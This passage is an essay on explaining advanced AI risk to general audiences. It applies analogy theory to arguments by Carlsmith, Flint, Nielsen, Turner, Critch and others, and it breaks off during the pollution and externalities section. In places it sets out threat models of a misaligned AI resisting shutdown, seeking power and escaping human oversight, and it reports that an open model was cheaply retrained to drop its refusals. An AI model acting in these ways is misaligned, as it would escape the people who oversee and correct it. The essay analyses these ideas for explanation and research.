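# Explaining advanced AI risk to general audiences: pollution, toxic environments, careful engineering and other analogies

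## What has to be explained, and what an analogy does

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Others in the field think this is unlikely or confused. Those who take the danger seriously have to explain it to voters, journalists and officials who know little about how AI works, which is difficult because the systems in question do not exist yet. So they compare advanced AI to pollution, to an untested bridge, or to the arrival of a second intelligent species. Such a comparison can teach an audience something true in half a minute, but it can also mislead them without either they or the speaker noticing.

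### The claim

The claim is that AI systems may become more capable than people, may pursue things nobody intended, and may then be impossible to correct.

Specialists use the term *superintelligence* for an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including scientific research, persuasion and planning as well as exam questions. *Agency* is the capacity to pursue goals by planning and acting. A program that answers a question and stops has little agency, while one that is told to run an advertising campaign, breaks the job into steps, carries them out and changes course when a step fails has much more. A "goal" here means the outcome that the system's actions keep steering toward, and using the word doesn't imply that the system is conscious.

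*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of something other than what its makers or users intended. It can occur without malice or a malfunction. Suppose a firm trains a system to raise its customer satisfaction scores, and the system learns to keep unhappy customers away from the survey. The scores go up, which is what the training rewarded, but the firm doesn't get the satisfied customers it wanted. *Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens next.

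Switching off an advanced AI system may be difficult or harmful. The usual argument is that a system with agency and a misaligned goal will, if it plans well, try to get around any attempt to stop it, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. Hospitals, banks and power grids might also depend on the system by then, so switching it off would do great harm in itself. Neither problem is serious with a weak system, because engineers can find the fault and repair it. People who reject the claim usually doubt that AI will get so capable, expect its makers to catch misalignment while the stakes are still small, or think that control will be easier than the argument supposes.

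### Who explains it, and to whom

Researchers explain the risks of advanced AI in talks and in books for general readers, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Robert Miles makes videos about them. Campaign groups such as PauseAI describe them on web pages, where they also ask readers to write to their representatives. Friends and colleagues also explain them to each other fairly often, without a script.

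The general audience for explanations of AI risk has changed fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. In the same survey of 5,119 people, Pew asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI. Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and that only 8% named robots or science fiction. Familiarity with AI varies more across the world. Pew's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), which covers 37 countries, found that the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI ranged from more than half in Japan and Germany to 4% in Bangladesh.

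Someone explaining AI risk in the United States rarely has to introduce AI from scratch. People most commonly picture a program that waits for a question and answers it. Such a program has hardly any agency, so much of the explainer's work is helping people picture a system that plans and acts by itself.

Scholars have recently begun to study the comparisons people use for AI, and Matthijs Maas sorted 55 of them in a 2023 review. But *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies on the blog Making Science Public, covers dozens of new papers and reports no academic analysis devoted to the metaphors of AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". The general theory of analogy is much better developed.

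### How an analogy works

An analogy uses something familiar, the *source*, to explain something unfamiliar, the *target*. The *mapping* is the set of claimed matches between parts of the source and parts of the target. A *disanalogy* is a difference between the source and the target that bears on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Having more in common does not necessarily make two things a better analogy, because only certain similarities and differences matter. The psychologist Dedre Gentner showed why in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. It does not matter to the comparison that both tend to be cylindrical, or that one is far bigger than the other.

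To say which ones, Gentner sorted what people know about a subject into three kinds. An attribute belongs to one thing, as in "the sun is yellow." A relation holds between two or more things, as in "the planet revolves around the sun." A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in "the sun's pull on the planet *causes* the planet to revolve around it." Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system then does roughly the following.

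1. Pair up the objects: the sun with the nucleus, a planet with an electron.
2. Drop the attributes. The nucleus is not yellow.
3. Carry the relations across, with the new objects in the old places: the electron revolves around the nucleus.
4. Where there are many relations to choose from, prefer those that hang together in a system. Gentner named this preference the systematicity principle.

The fourth step explains why people carry "more massive than" over to the atom and leave "hotter than" behind, even though both are relations of the same form between the sun and a planet. Gentner's explanation is that mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system of connected facts. In the solar system the force between two bodies is F = G·m₁m₂/R², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant, and each body accelerates by F divided by its own mass. If the pull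 were weaker, the distance would grow, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Cooling the sun by a thousand degrees would not change the pull, the distance or which body revolves around the other.

The corresponding formula for the atom is F = k·q₁q₂/R², with electric charges q₁ and q₂ in place of the masses and a different constant, k. The analogy is a good one because the two formulas have the same form, but the forces are different, which causes a problem discussed below.

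Gentner had some evidence that people interpret analogies in this way. She had people write out what they took comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges classed each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of the objects did not. People also rated analogies as most apt when they had written the most relational material about them. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults also judge an analogy more *sound* when the two sides share a connected structure. This should worry an explainer a little, because the impression of soundness comes from how well the parts fit together, and a listener can have it without knowing whether the target really works that way. Gentner wrote in 1983 that her rules describe how people derive an analogy's meaning, and that whether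 the resulting inferences are plausible is "a separate matter".

Analogies teach because people go beyond the matches they already know about. When a relation in the source connects to the shared system and the target has no counterpart for it, people carry the relation over to the target. Gentner (2025), in her encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, calls the result a candidate inference. She says it should fit the structure of the mapping, be consistent with what one already knows about the target, and serve the purpose at hand if there is one. A newcomer has almost no way to check an inference against known facts. Someone learning about the atom for the first time knows nothing about atoms that a bad inference could contradict, and most people are in that position with superintelligence.

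The comparison of the atom to a solar system is a well-studied case from school science. In *Upper Secondary Students' Understanding*, Taber (2013) asked students about the forces in atoms and in solar systems. Nearly all could identify the force at work in the solar system, but only a small proportion could do so for the atom. *Alternative conceptions of the atom*, an online discussion of students' mistakes, reports that it is not unusual for learners to think gravity holds the atom together, and treats this as a possible sign that the analogy is unhelpful. The analogy may not be to blame, since gravity may simply be the first long-range pull that comes to a student's mind. But structure-mapping would predict this error, because students who don't know what force holds the atom together can carry over the one they know from the solar system.

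The students had trouble with the solar system too. Most failed to apply Newton's third law (that two bodies pull on each other equally) to either system. The Royal Society of Chemistry warns in its notes for teachers that students may know the source less well than the teacher assumes. Here, a *prerequisite* is anything an audience must already believe or understand before an explanation can work. An analogy removes some prerequisites and adds others, which always include a working knowledge of the source.

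If the explainer offers no source for the analogy, listeners may look for their own, and people are not good at finding suitable ones. Gentner describes a 2015 study in which Trench and Minervino asked participants to argue for a course of action in a scenario that paralleled a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, without telling them about the parallel. 70% of participants recalled the film and used it when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the two shared only underlying relations. Similarly, a listener who has to find a comparison for dangerous AI will probably think first of a film with a robot in it, even if its plot has little to do with misalignment.

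### Known matches, known differences and open questions

Gentner's theory covers how people read an analogy. To discuss what an analogy supports, philosophers of science use different terms, which Mary Hesse developed in a 1966 book on models in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces these terms back to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities between source and target, and the *negative analogy* of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart.

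| Solar system | Atom | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The sun pulls on the planets | The nucleus pulls on the electrons | Positive |
| The sun far outweighs the planets | The nucleus far outweighs the electrons | Positive |
| Mass sets the strength of the pull | Charge sets the strength of the pull | Negative |
| Planets attract one another | Electrons repel one another | Negative |
| Planets lie close to a single plane | Atoms are roughly spherical | Negative |
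| Planets follow oval orbits | Unknown in 1913 | Neutral, at that date |

The contrast between the flat solar system and the roughly spherical atom comes from Taber's *An analogy for the atom*, which also notes, among other differences, that planets may have moons and that atoms, unlike solar systems, seldom occur alone. Most such differences are harmless. Whether a difference counts as a disanalogy depends on what one is trying to conclude. For example, electrons' lack of moons doesn't matter if one only wants to explain that an atom is mostly empty space.

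Researchers value the neutral analogy because it suggests what to try next. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom had electrons in circular orbits. Planets move in ovals, and another physicist got better results by trying oval orbits for electrons, as Scientific American's *Why It's Okay to Teach Wrong Ideas in Physics* recounts. Within a few years quantum mechanics had made the whole picture of orbits obsolete, but image searches for "the atom" still return the miniature solar system nearly every time. A good analogy can long outlive the theory it came from, so Taber (2001), in *When the analogy breaks down*, tells teachers to stress an analogy's limits when they use it.

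For superintelligence, the neutral column, which lists the features that may or may not carry over from the familiar case, is very long. It includes much of what a listener would most like to know, such as how fast such a system would arrive, what it would pursue, and whether its makers could see trouble coming. If the familiar case is vivid, listeners will use it to fill in these unknowns unless the speaker prevents it.

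### Making clear, showing possible, arguing likely

People use analogies for at least three purposes, and the same comparison can serve one of them well and another badly.

The most modest purpose of an analogy is to make an idea clear. A teacher who says that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun gives the class a picture of the atom, but no reason to believe it. An analogy used this way should be judged only by whether it gives students the right idea.

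A second purpose is to show that something is possible. The earth is under a constant pull toward the sun and has not fallen into it, which refutes the claim that any body under such a pull must sooner or later fall into the centre. One real case is enough to refute a general claim that something could never happen, even if the source and the target differ in most other ways. Philosophers also describe a slightly stronger use, in which the analogy shows that an idea is worth considering. Darwin compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals in this way, then tested his hypothesis against a large number of facts. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that the comparison made the hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree".

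The third purpose, to argue that something is *likely*, requires far more of an analogy. Suppose the student now concludes that atoms must be stable for billions of years, since solar systems are. The positive analogy supports this, since both have a central pull, a heavy middle and light bodies going round it. But by the physics of 1911 the conclusion was wrong. An electric charge that moves in a circle gives off energy, so an orbiting electron ought to spiral into the nucleus in far less than a second, whereas a planet loses almost no energy. (Real atoms are stable, but for reasons that have no counterpart among the planets.) The solar system's stability depends on a cause that the 1911 model of the atom lacked, so no number of other similarities could justify the student's conclusion.

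Counting similarities is not enough to judge an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" that they too had inhabitants. Among later readers, Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so weak, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the other features that might matter. Both seem right, since they were answering different questions. Reid gave grounds for wondering about life on other planets but almost none for expecting it, because he had not shown that any of these similarities has much to do with producing life.

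A close structural match can even mislead. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and one might argue from this that there could be life on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold hinders life, so the warmer Mars is the better candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conditions from the philosopher Paul Bartha that address this problem. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature being inferred, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy to prevent it.

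Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and someone might argue from this that advanced AI will also fail badly and often in its early decades. Boilers exploded because of weak iron, unreliable gauges, and owners who ran them too hard for profit. The first cause doesn't apply to AI, but AI developers may well face the same commercial pressure, and they may lack reliable ways to monitor their systems. The argument is only as good as the evidence on those two points, and once we have that evidence, the comparison with boilers adds little.

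Bartha's conditions allow connections weaker than known causes, and the encyclopedia gives an example of an analogy that succeeded without a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that points attract the fluid, and guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with the thirteenth, but he ended with the words "Let the experiment be made", and people could make it. Nobody can run the corresponding experiment on an existential catastrophe and afterwards report the result. Researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems, but for the rest, moving from "possible" to "likely" requires independent evidence that the relevant causes are present. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that people typically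 resort to analogy in subjects they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. That is a fair description of superintelligence, and a reason to be modest about what any single comparison can establish.

### Three questions for every comparison

We can assess an analogy by asking what it maps, which prerequisite it removes, and which false inference it may lead readers to make. Comparing the atom to the solar system maps a central pull and the motion that results from it. Readers no longer have to imagine from nothing an object that nobody can see, but they may wrongly infer that the pull is gravity.

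The questions apply to reassuring comparisons as much as to alarming ones. People often call AI a tool, like a hammer. The comparison maps a relation in which a person uses a device to extend their reach for some purpose and keeps the responsibility. This mapping has merit in medicine. *Metaphors for AI* describes a 2025 paper in which Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that words such as "assistant" and "ally" shift responsibility away from the radiologist, while "tool" keeps it in place. The comparison also removes a large prerequisite, since people can follow it without knowing how an AI system works. The false inference is that AI does nothing until someone picks it up and stops when they put it down. That is true of a hammer and nearly true of a chatbot, but it becomes less true the more agency a system has, and the argument about risk concerns systems with a great deal of agency.

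## Explanations that ask the audience to assume less

Someone who thinks of AI as a tool, like a hammer, will quickly reject the usual argument for AI risk, because it assumes a machine that acts by itself. An explainer can defend that assumption, but several people have instead looked for an argument that works without it, and some have tried to drop other assumptions as well.

### What the classic argument requires

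*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) sets out the classic argument in six premises. In outline, very capable AI systems will become feasible by 2070, some of them will seek power in ways nobody intended, and this will permanently disempower all of humanity. Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises implied a risk of about 5%. His low and high estimates gave a range from about 1% to about 40%.

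Similarly, an audience member who gives each of six premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With three such premises, the chance would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Dropping premises can therefore raise the probability a lot, but stating the same assumptions in fewer sentences can't. Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises, and it still came out at about 5%, because the same things had to be true.

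In popular form, the argument often comes with five prerequisites.

- Machine agency. Explainers usually add *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to gather resources and keep itself running. This is contested. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the idea don't establish a version strong enough to support the conclusion.
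- Superintelligence. AI won't stop at roughly human ability.
- A sudden takeoff. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. In the sudden version, AI systems do AI research, which produces better AI researchers, and the whole process outruns any human response.
- A single dominant system. One AI gets so far ahead that nothing else can check it.
- Some knowledge of machine learning. Developers train modern AI systems on data and do not write out their behaviour rule by rule. A listener who doesn't know this will reasonably ask why the programmers can't just add a rule against harming people.

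Most researchers who worry about AI are much less convinced than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that one AI will rapidly gain the ability to defeat everyone, according to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Audiences also think the argument requires things it doesn't, most often malice, consciousness and robot bodies. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader named Eugene Norman argues that today's AI won't lead to superintelligence because "There's no becoming self aware in the algorithms." But the argument concerns only what a system does. Specialists sometimes add to the confusion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists "situational awareness" among the preconditions. The term means only that a system can tell that it is an AI and whether it is still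 in training, but a newcomer could easily take it to mean consciousness.

A system also doesn't need malice to cause harm. The one that kept unhappy customers away from a survey didn't hate them. It doesn't need a body either, if it can move money, write software and pay people to do physical work. A speaker who mentions these points asks the audience to accept three fewer beliefs and still reaches the same conclusion. Leaving out a premise that the argument does need usually weakens the conclusion.

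### Flint's argument from human power

Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) is a thorough attempt to find the least a person must believe to think AI deserves attention. His case doesn't depend on assumptions about agency, the speed of takeoff, or whether there will be one powerful system or many.

Flint starts with the systems that already shape the future of life on Earth, such as courts, governments and finance. All of them use people as building blocks. If every judge, lawyer and clerk stayed at home, nobody would serve a summons. Google's search engine can answer a query without human help, but it would stop working without the people who maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover on Mars can do a few things unaided, but it affects the future only through the people who study its data. Flint thinks AI may give us the first powerful systems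 that don't need people inside them. At this stage he claims only that such systems deserve a closer look, as an object in the solar system would if it moved unlike any known planet or comet.

Flint's concern starts with two human habits. People tend to build powerful systems once they can and use them for their own ends, and they improve anything they can tinker with, as they have with aeroplanes, cookware and phones. Nobody can tinker with a human mind by trial and error, so every powerful institution contains parts that don't improve in this way. A court can upgrade its software but not its judges' brains. If a system has no human parts, people can improve all of it, and Flint expects its power to grow over years or decades, along with that of the people who deploy it.

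Flint allows that people could lose this power within minutes to a runaway system, lose it after decades, or keep it for good. In each case, people gain power quickly for a time, and he thinks history makes that worrying by itself. Even leaving AI aside, existential risk is much higher than it was a few thousand years ago, and Flint attributes this to the growth of human power. Another quick gain should, by default, raise the risk again.

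This conclusion is much weaker than a claim about loss of control. It could be true even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because the owners could use their systems to fight a ruinous war. The argument also implies only that the risk will rise, not how high it is or how far it will rise. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought this sort of argument basically works but shows only that AI risk is worth looking into.

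Flint also assumes more than he appears to. By the standard he applies to Google, a system without human building blocks would have to run its own data centres and power stations. Many listeners will doubt that anyone can build such a system soon. He could probably assume less, since a bank that had automated nine-tenths of its work could already be improved much faster than one that hadn't.

The historical step needs more care. Flint writes of a "ten thousand year trendline", but if Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute is right about the timing, the evidence is closer to one or two observations than to a trend. In his talk *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen says that humanity was not at risk of extinction in 1900, that the great powers could plausibly threaten its existence by 1960, and that bioengineering had plausibly brought world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors by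 2026. On this account, human power grew for nearly all of those ten thousand years, through farming, gunpowder and steam, without creating much risk of extinction, and then the risk jumped within a lifetime.

Flint is probably right that total existential risk has gone up, even though human power reduces some risks by letting people track asteroids and make vaccines. Flint accepts that quick gains in power have sometimes lowered existential risk. But natural risks were probably small to begin with, so there wasn't much for human power to remove. Our species has lasted roughly 3,000 centuries, and if nature had posed even a 1% chance of extinction in each, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion.

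A better counterexample comes from a postscript to Nielsen's earlier talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025). Suppose you had told people in 5,000 BCE that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would probably have predicted widespread destruction, but what followed included the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen adds that it would be foolish to assume governance will improve fast enough this time. Flint similarly compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and influence. This would probably go badly, though it might not if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser. On this view, the danger is that power grows faster than the institutions that restrain it. Anyone who accepts this can stop arguing about the trendline and ask how fast AI and its regulation are each developing.

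### Nielsen's argument from dangerous knowledge

Explainers usually focus on a superintelligence that escapes human control, and Nielsen gave the 2025 talk partly because he thought this premise was losing them listeners. People who are used to controlling their technology find it implausible and then dismiss existential risk altogether. Nielsen doesn't deny that AI could escape control, but he thinks the more basic problem is the power that superintelligent machines would confer, whether people or the machines themselves end up using it.

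He asks his audience to assume superintelligence, then argues that a deep understanding of nature can't include only the helpful parts. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern materials, semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Nature may contain what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but superintelligence could search far faster than human scientists and make the results available to people with little expertise.

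Some of those people would use them. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about an apocalypse, and their attacks killed dozens. AI companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests. But the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, whom Nielsen cites, found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with such requests cost only a few hundred dollars.

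Nielsen uses fire to argue that immense destruction can be cheap to cause, which many people feel is impossible. One person can start a fire for nothing, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. The comparison suits a general audience because it needs no knowledge of AI and shows that large harms don't always take large efforts. However, it doesn't show that anything as cheap as a match could end humanity.

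Nielsen avoids a disputed premise about machines, but his argument depends on another disputed premise, that nature allows recipes for ruin. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thought such recipes extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong. The change may still be worthwhile, because most people find it easier to imagine a terrible person with a powerful tool than a tool with plans of its own.

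It also changes the remedy. If the danger is loss of control, the natural response is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. But even an obedient superintelligence is dangerous if the danger is power. Nielsen points out that fire safety requires changes to the world outside the matchbox, and he wants more work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies. He also argues that much alignment work makes things worse, because it makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.

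The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate, alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of making AI safe, and a part the market will pay for anyway. A newcomer can ignore whether there will be one dominant system or many, but a funder choosing between alignment and governance may have to consider it.

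### A book that nobody should open

*AI as a natural disaster* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes postponing discussion of an AI's agency, without denying that agency. It argues that talk of a "malignant AI" makes people ask why the AI would want to kill everyone. They think of Skynet, the AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and conclude that a real AI would have no reason to hate them. The speaker then has to explain instrumental convergence to people who are losing patience.

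The post begins with a hypothetical book that contains a flawless plan for killing all humans. Any sensible person would burn it, even if 99 people in 100 would never use it, because a 1% chance of killing everyone alive is equivalent to about 80 million deaths on average. An AI that could work out the plan would be as dangerous as the book. The post concludes that anyone who calls such an AI safe has the burden of proof.

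The comparison works very well against the false prerequisites of malice and consciousness, since nobody thinks a book has either. But it assumes, as the post acknowledges in a footnote, that such a plan exists, that the AI could find it almost instantly, and that nobody could stop the search. Together these assumptions come close to superintelligence plus a sudden takeoff. The argument also still depends on agency, because somebody has to carry out the plan, and the post later treats its 1% as the chance that the AI is misaligned. Finally, the comparison may lead readers to think that a clever enough system could plan perfectly by thought alone, when real plans tend to need some trial and error and facts that nobody has written down.

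One reader replied that most people outside the forum immediately see the danger of building something much smarter than humans without being sure of its motives. This is one person's experience, but if it is typical, explainers who avoid describing AI as an agent are putting effort into removing a premise that most listeners would accept.

### Two sentences or five propositions

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* reduces the argument to two sentences: many experts believe that people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than themselves, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control what these AIs do. The wording is plain, but it drops only three of the classic premises, which are the sudden takeoff, the single system and the machine learning. "Far smarter" still means superintelligence, and the worry about control makes little sense without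 misalignment and some agency. The first sentence also requires the listener to trust experts, who disagree on this subject, as the Center itself acknowledges. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* relies instead on what the heads of AI companies have said they intend to build, which a listener can look up.

The Center also gives sensible advice about the conversation around the two sentences. It suggests starting from shared values (everyone wants technology that works as intended), pointing to real incidents, admitting uncertainty and leaving people with some hope. It recommends listening first, because a worry about jobs is often a worry about losing control of one's life, which is already close to the subject of AI risk.

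The Center prefers "human extinction" to "existential risk" and "keeping AIs under human control" to "alignment", but the plainer terms lose some of the meaning. "Human extinction" doesn't cover a future in which people survive with no say in what happens, and "under human control" leaves out the harm that people could do with an obedient system, which is Nielsen's main concern. The plainer terms are usually right for a short chat, provided the speaker remembers what they leave out when someone asks a follow-up question.

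*Simpler explanations of AGI risk* (2023) offers a script that is nearly as short. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) It opens with the claim that people will make AI smarter than themselves, and that this AI will by default treat people the way people have treated the species they accidentally wiped out. The author suggests that the speaker can stop there with some listeners, and advises against discussing details such as what "smarter" means. That keeps the conversation short, but a listener who asks about "smarter" is asking about one of the main premises and deserves an answer.

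Alex Turner, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, took nearly the opposite approach in a 2025 talk to alumni of Grinnell College. He listed five premises: the AI is far smarter than any person who has ever lived; it has goals; those goals conflict with human goals; a sufficiently brilliant entity can exploit weaknesses in society to gain massive influence; and the AI achieves its goals best by stopping people from getting in the way. If all five hold, the AI tries to gain that influence and succeeds, possibly killing everyone.

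Turner removed as many assumptions as he could without weakening the conclusion. He defined "smart" as able to complete difficult and novel tasks, so his audience didn't have to decide whether machines really think. He also explained that the AI needn't dislike anyone. He did describe a sudden takeoff, but none of the five propositions requires one.

His audience had more to accept than the Center's would, but they could see exactly where they disagreed. An alumnus might doubt, for example, that the AI's goals would conflict with ours. Turner has some sympathy with that doubt because he doesn't think giving an AI the intended goals is an especially hard computer science problem, though he still puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Someone who hears only the two sentences could express the same doubt only as a general feeling that control might be easier than the experts fear.

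### What each explanation gives up

| Explanation | Prerequisites removed | Prerequisites kept or added | Conclusion reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | Agency, superintelligence, sudden takeoff, single system, machine learning | Powerful systems that run without people; a link between power and risk | A quick gain in human power will, by default, raise existential risk |
| Nielsen (2025) | Loss of control, agency, single system | Superintelligence; recipes for ruin; institutions that may not keep up | Superintelligence is dangerous even if people control it |
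| *AI as a natural disaster* | Malice, consciousness, and at first agency | Superintelligence; a deadly plan that AI could find almost instantly | Anyone who calls such an AI safe has to prove it |
| Center for AI Safety | Sudden takeoff, single system, machine learning | Superintelligence, misalignment and some agency; trust in experts | People may be unable to control AI |
| Turner | Malice, sudden takeoff, single system, machine learning | Superintelligence, agency, conflicting goals, a society with weaknesses to exploit | AI would try to gain massive influence and succeed, possibly killing everyone |

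An argument with fewer premises is usually easier to accept but less useful as a guide to action. A doctor who tells a patient "you have an infection" will be right more often than one who says "you have a bacterial infection in your left kidney", but the patient needs the more specific diagnosis to get the right treatment.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has only two premises: AI is likely to change life faster and more dramatically than anything since our species began, and such change is hard to steer. The premises imply only that things could go very badly. The paper recommends competent governments, a better understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law, which are all sensible, but most people would want them even if AI didn't exist. *The Problem* makes the much stronger claim that building superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous,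 so it can call for an aggressive policy response to prevent that particular outcome.

The premise of a sudden takeoff is easier to drop than some others, and the argument loses little without it. Flint recalls that people in the field stopped relying on it because the situation looked worrying with or without one. *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Zhang, 2026) assumes neither a sudden takeoff nor a single system, but its argument still ends in catastrophe. It covers machine learning in a sentence or two, saying that developers can't specify what these systems will want and can only grow and shape them.

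The assumption that AI has agency is harder to drop, because alignment research makes most sense as a remedy for systems that pursue the wrong things. Some explanations drop it anyway. Some of these treat the damage as an externality, a harm that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. Others appeal to substrate-needs convergence, the contested argument that self-sustaining machines would drift toward making Earth unlivable for biological life.

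Agency may also be getting easier to explain. Flint later thought his essay fitted GPT-3, which produced text on request, better than arguments from agency did. By 2026, Zhang could point to the enormous economic and military incentives to build AI that pursues goals. A listener can understand those incentives without any theory of how machines come to have goals.

A speaker can use an undemanding argument honestly by asking for no more than it supports. Flint's argument supports asking a legislator to hold a hearing on AI or to pay someone to look into the danger. It doesn't support asking her to ban large training runs or to fund a particular kind of alignment research, which, as Shah points out, takes much more specific and detailed arguments. If she agrees with Flint's argument and then finds her agreement treated as support for a ban, she has good reason to feel misled.

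## Pollution and climate change: harm that nobody intends

Pollution is a familiar example of serious harm that nobody wants, so it suits explainers who would rather not begin with machines that have goals. A power company burns coal to sell electricity, and the smoke makes people downwind ill, though they may not be its customers. This harm is an externality. The company doesn't intend it, but burns more coal than it would if it had to pay their medical bills.

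The comparison with AI matches these parts:

| Pollution | Advanced AI |
|---|---|
| A company that burns coal | A company that develops or deploys AI |
| The electricity it sells | The work its AI systems do |
| Smoke and carbon dioxide | Harmful side effects of those systems |
| People downwind | The public |
| Emission limits and carbon taxes | Rules for AI companies |

How the rows connect matters more than any single row. In both columns, whoever decides how much to produce keeps the gain while most of the harm falls on others, so production goes past the point where it benefits people overall. A listener can accept this without believing that machines are malicious, conscious or capable of agency, and without thinking badly of anyone who works at an AI company.

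The relation clearly holds for some harms that AI already does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that assesses people awaiting trial, whose biases are more likely to hurt the accused than the authorities that bought it. Future generations can't penalise a company at all, so according to the paper, companies are likely to spend too little on preventing harm to them. The relation holds less clearly for an existential catastrophe, because that would harm the company too.

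### From side effects to extinction

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, called externalities the most likely source of existential risk. He uses "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

Critch gives the example of Alice, who pollutes the air because driving gets her to work on time. She harms everybody, including herself, but only a tiny share of the harm falls on her. Countries face the same choice on a larger scale. A country that gives up fossil fuels early falls behind economically and bears that loss alone, while the whole world shares the benefit. Critch expects an economy full of AI systems to go wrong in the same way, with harm coming from the systems' combined actions even if each one does exactly what its owner wants.

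Like Nielsen, Critch thinks the market will pay for alignment anyway. He expects companies to neglect the problem of getting many systems with different owners to cooperate, which is difficult and earns nobody much money. He compares the outcome to a patient who gets a large medical bill because the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient each left checking the insurance to someone else. All of them wanted the patient to get care, and the failure was "no one in particular's fault".

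The difficult part of the argument is getting from many small harms to extinction. Alice can ignore her share of the damage because it stays small. If it grew until it threatened her life, she would have a good reason to stop, and so would everyone else. Critch therefore has to explain why AI companies and governments wouldn't notice the danger and stop in time.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, offer an explanation in the form of a story. Companies automate their management, because those that keep human managers can't match the prices of those that don't. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other, since they all work faster that way, and eventually they can supply one another with everything they need. Human auditors can't follow their records. Even the boards of these companies can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time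 people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. (At the end the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which belongs with the comparisons to a toxic environment.)

The scenario could happen without a sudden takeoff or a single dominant system, but only if competitive pressure overrode regulation nearly everywhere for years. That doesn't always happen. Regulators still require airliners to carry two pilots, although airlines would save money by flying with one.

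### Ten firms and a shared cost

Firms can harm themselves without any of them being reckless. Suppose ten firms can each deploy an AI system. Deploying earns a firm 10 and imposes a cost of 2 on each of the ten firms, including the one that deploys. Whatever the other nine do, a firm is better off by 10 − 2 = 8 if it deploys, so all ten do. Each firm then earns 10 from its own system and loses 2 from each of the ten systems, ending with 10 − 20 = −10. If none had deployed, each would have ended with 0.

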